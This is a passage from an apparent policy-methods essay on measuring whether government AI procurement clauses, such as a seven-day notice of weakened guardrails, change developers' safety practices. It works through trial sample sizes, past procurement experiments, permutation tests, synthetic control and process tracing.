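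### How many contracts would a trial need?

A common approximation for the number of contracts in each group is:

*n ≈ 16σ² / δ²*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between contracts, and *δ* is the smallest effect the agency wants to detect. The 16 comes from rounding 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the agency wants to detect an effect of 10 points, each group needs 16 × 400 ÷ 100 = 64 contracts. The 160 solicitations in the example would leave some room for cancellations.

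Detecting a smaller effect would take many more contracts, such as 256 per group for an effect of 5 points. If records are missing and researchers can trace only half of the solicitations to a contract, they must start with 128 solicitations per group to end up with 64 contracts.

The formula assumes that contracts are independent, which is wrong if a few vendors win most of them. Suppose the agency randomises by vendor, each vendor holds five contracts, and half of the variation in scores comes from differences between vendors. Each group then needs three times as many contracts, or 192, held by about 39 vendors.

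### Can a buyer treat bidders differently?

European buyers must treat all bidders in a competition equally, so they can't demand a safety test from one and excuse another. US agencies have traditionally had to treat contractors fairly and impartially, but not all the same. Under either system, randomising between solicitations is safer than randomising between bidders for the same contract. If each solicitation states when the clause starts, everyone competing for that contract faces the same terms.

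Federal agencies also can't randomly omit terms that are already compulsory in new solicitations, such as those in the White House memo and the GSA clause. They could still randomise an additional term, how they check compliance, or the order in which they update existing contracts. They should exclude from the randomisation any system where a year without the clause could endanger people.

GSA has applied different terms to vendors in the same programme before. In 2016 it began piloting a clause that makes vendors report details of their sales, and the pilot was voluntary at first for existing Schedule contractors (Federal Register, 2016). In its evaluation for the 2020 financial year, GSA found that the pilot met or exceeded its targets and was ready for "careful, focused expansion". But vendors that found the reports easy were presumably more likely to volunteer, and meeting a target doesn't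 show what vendors would have done without the clause. GSA could have learned more by making a random half of the volunteers wait a year to join.

### Trials that governments have already run

Governments have run randomised trials in procurement, but the known examples changed officials' working conditions, an email, or a form, rather than a safety term.

The US example with the closest setting is *Increasing procurement efficiency by automating market research*, from GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences. Between July 2024 and January 2025, the researchers randomly assigned contracting officers with newly posted opportunities to one of three groups. The first received no email, the second received an email encouraging them to consider a certified small business, and the third received the same encouragement with a link to a list of suitable firms. Small businesses won 4.9% of the opportunities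 in the group without emails, 3.9% with encouragement alone and 6.5% with the list. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a rise from 4.9% to 6.5%. By the sample-size formula, that would have required roughly 3,400 usable opportunities per group, but the researchers sent only 3,086 emails with lists. They had also expected to match 60–80% of all the opportunities in the study to later awards or postings, but could match only about half because the two federal databases share few identifiers.

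The emails also seem to have arrived after officers had made the important decisions. Only 4.52% of recipients opened the link, so the trial mainly tested the offer of help rather than the help itself. An AI trial should record whether vendors received and understood the clause, because otherwise a finding of no effect might only mean that vendors hadn't read it.

An older trial randomised vendors themselves. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Industrial Funding Fee Reports* covers 18,477 vendors that report certain sales on a website and pay GSA a fee of 0.75% on them. In the third quarter of 2014, some had to promise that their information was true before filling in the form. Their median reported sales were $445 higher than the other vendors', and GSA collected an extra $1.59 million in fees that quarter. They kept seeing the promise, but the difference was not significant in any of the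 next four quarters.

The $1.59 million probably came mostly from a few vendors. If all 18,477 had reported another $445 in sales, the fees would have risen by only about $62,000. A few large companies can largely determine the average even in a trial with thousands of vendors. The idea for the promise came from a psychology paper that the journal later retracted because of doubts about its data, which makes the temporary effect harder to interpret.

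The government of Punjab, Pakistan, took part in a trial with 600 procurement officers between 2014 and 2017. J-PAL's *The Effect of Increased Autonomy vs. Performance Pay on Procurement Officers’ Performance* describes the trial, which compared giving officers more autonomy with giving them financial rewards. It shows that a government can randomise the working rules of purchasing staff for years. A similar trial in AI procurement could randomly give some officers training or a technical adviser and measure whether their vendors comply more often.

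### One model serves both groups

Suppose 300 vendors join a trial and all of them build on models from the same five developers. The clause raises the early group's scores by 10 points, six from vendors' own tests and four from better safety documents that the developers wrote in response. The developers give those documents to every customer, so the later group also gains four points and the measured effect is only six points.

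This is the same spillover problem that makes a triple difference too small, and adding more vendors to the trial wouldn't solve it.

The agency could instead randomise by developer and apply the clause first to every product built on models from, say, three of six developers. The trial would then have six independent units, however many vendors took part. The three developers whose customers had to comply first would probably not accept this, since those vendors might switch to a competitor's model.

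### Six developers and 20 possible draws

If a government randomly selects three of only six developers to follow a procurement rule, researchers can use a permutation test to assess the rule's effect. They list every group of three that could have been selected and calculate the difference in safety practices between each group and the other three developers. The one-sided p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

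For example, the affected developers gain 12, 9 and 7 points, and the others gain 6, 4 and 1. Of the 20 ways to divide the six developers into two groups of three, no other gives a difference as large, so the p-value is 0.05. If the affected developers had instead gained 12, 9 and 4, and the others 7, 6 and 1, four of the 20 divisions would give a difference at least as large as the one observed. The p-value would then be 0.20, even though the affected developers gained almost four points more on average.

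| Developers affected | Total | Possible choices | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 10 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 |

Asking each model 10,000 questions instead of 500 makes its score more precise but doesn't change this table, because the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of developers.

The simple test is exact if chance decided which developers the rule affected. But developers choose whether to seek government customers, so safety-minded companies might be more likely to be affected. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) develops a related test that doesn't need random assignment. It performs well with as few as three affected and three unaffected groups, but it still requires certain conditions and much more data within each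 group than a single yearly safety score for each developer would provide.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is even harder to study because it directly affected only one developer. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) explains that in such cases researchers have only one estimate from the affected side and struggle to say how uncertain it is. Several tests exist, but they need assumptions that can be strong in practice. For instance, a researcher might have to assume that Anthropic's practices would normally vary from year to year about as much as its rivals' do.

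### A synthetic developer

Researchers who study a single affected unit often build a comparison from several unaffected ones, a method called synthetic control. They choose weights so that the mixture matches the affected unit before the rule, then follow both afterwards. In this invented example, the mixture gives developers B and C equal weight:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (rule applies to A) |
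|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 | 44 | 48 | 60 |
| Developer B | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 |
| Developer C | 50 | 54 | 58 | 62 |
| Half B, half C | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 |

The mixture matches A exactly for three years, so the estimated effect in the fourth is 60 − 52 = 8 points.

The unaffected companies in such a mixture are called "donors". Frontier developers make poor donors because most of them also want government customers and may copy what the affected developer does.

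The standard method uses weights between zero and one that add up to one, so the mixture can never score higher than its highest-scoring donor. If developer A had scored 70 in the first year, no combination of B and C could have matched it. This matters for AI because the companies with the best safety scores are often the ones of most interest.

With only three years of data, a close match could also easily be a coincidence. Wan and colleagues' transparency index covers no more than three years, and its method kept changing. A researcher could build a longer history by running old tests on archived models, but that history would cover only the models' behaviour.

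### Tracing the cause inside one company

In process tracing, researchers look for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its effect in a single case. This method suits frontier AI better than a statistical comparison because one developer can leave many internal records. Evidence is useful if it would be common under one explanation and rare under another.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks a contract and a voluntary commitment are equally likely to have caused a new safety test. The researcher judges that a search would find a planning document citing the contract clause 60% of the time if the contract was the cause, and 5% of the time if the commitment was. Finding one makes the contract 12 times as likely as the commitment, or about 92% likely. A proper search that finds nothing lowers the contract's probability to about 30%. The starting odds and the 60% and 5% figures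 are judgments, and the researcher should write them down before opening the files.

Two documents don't count as independent evidence if one copies the other. If a lawyer writes that GSA requires a test and five managers forward the email, the researcher still has one piece of evidence.

### What the seven-day notice would leave behind

The duty to report weaker guardrails within seven days is a good case for process tracing because its wording is specific. If a developer starts running the same guardrail tests before and after each update and reports any serious decline to its government contractors, the duty could be the cause. The White House accord is also a plausible cause, since the internal controls promised in it could include the same tests.

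| Evidence | If the clause caused the change | If a commitment caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Plans define a "material" decline and cite the seven-day deadline | Plans cite the accord or the developer's safety framework |
| Timing | Work starts after the June draft or before a covered contract | Work starts after the pledge or before an audit it requires |
| People in charge | Federal sales and contract lawyers ask for the test | The safety team or a board committee asks for it |
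| Coverage | Models sold to government come first | All powerful models come first, including unreleased ones |
| Negotiations | Contractors ask for test results, and the developer prices the work | The test exists before any contractor asks |
| After losing federal work | The developer drops the test or the notices | The test continues |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Miller found that contractors kept their hiring practices after their contracts ended. A test that a developer continues after losing federal customers could still have begun because of a contract. But if the developer dropped the test soon after losing them, that would be fairly strong evidence that the clause was the reason for it.

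GSA's change of wording could also help show whether a developer is following its rules. Alston & Bird described the June draft as requiring seven days' notice of weaker guardrails, which a developer could read as advance notice. The final text, as quoted by Will, requires the contractor to tell the government "within seven calendar days", which sounds more like a report afterwards. If a developer planned in August to pause for a week before updates, then in October replaced the pause with a report after updates, it was probably following GSA, since a general promise of internal controls wouldn't explain the switch.

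Contracts between companies may be the most useful files. Legal 500 advises contractors to update supplier agreements so that model providers give them the information they need for their notices. A draft agreement would show what the contractor requested and what the developer refused and perhaps charged. If the developer answered that it already ran the tests and would forward the results, the clause probably led to a notice but no additional testing.

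Public comments on the June draft are another dated source, since they were due by August 3. A developer that told GSA it had no way to measure weaker guardrails would have trouble claiming later that it had always tested for them. But companies write comments to influence the rule and have a reason to exaggerate the work involved, so a budget request to the company's own managers is better evidence of cost.

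Interviews have a similar problem, because a developer's executives would probably prefer to credit the company's values for the test, and GSA officials would prefer to credit GSA. A researcher could ask engineers to describe how the test began, without mentioning either explanation, and then compare their answers with the dates of the earliest code and test results. Former employees may speak more freely, though some will hold a grudge.

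The researcher should also look for other causes, such as California's frontier AI law or the July attack on Hugging Face. A plan that mentions none of these could have come from an engineer who thought the test was a good idea.

### Records a government would need to release

The small-business trial shows how much researchers can lose when two databases don't share an identifier. For AI, a government would need to publish the following records or share them with researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

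| Record | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier for each solicitation, contract, option and order | Public | To follow a purchase from start to finish |
| The exact clause text and the dates it was sent, accepted and applied | Public | To separate early contracts from late ones |
| Each product's model, version, developer and reseller | Public where possible | To find vendors that share a model |
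| Results of any random draw, and the analysis plan | Public, with the draw released after the trial if necessary | To stop anyone from changing the comparison |
| Change notices, with the dates of the change, its discovery and the notice | Researchers, with public totals | To compare notices with outside tests |
| Government test results, including passes | Researchers, with public summaries | To measure behaviour without relying on vendors |
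| Losing bids and refused terms | Researchers | To see whether a clause drove companies away |
| Negotiation drafts | Researchers, with the companies' consent | To trace who asked for a practice |

Suppose a developer weakens a filter on June 1, discovers the problem on June 20 and reports it on June 22. The report comes two days after the start of the seven-day period if the period begins at discovery, or three weeks after if it begins when the filter was weakened. A file that contains only the date of the notice, June 22, can't show how quickly the developer detects its own mistakes.

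Some of these records could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. The government could remove technical details, delay publication until the developer has fixed a weakness, and let approved researchers analyse the rest on a secure computer. It should include that access in the solicitation, because vendors could reasonably object or ask for payment if an agency added it after awarding the contract.
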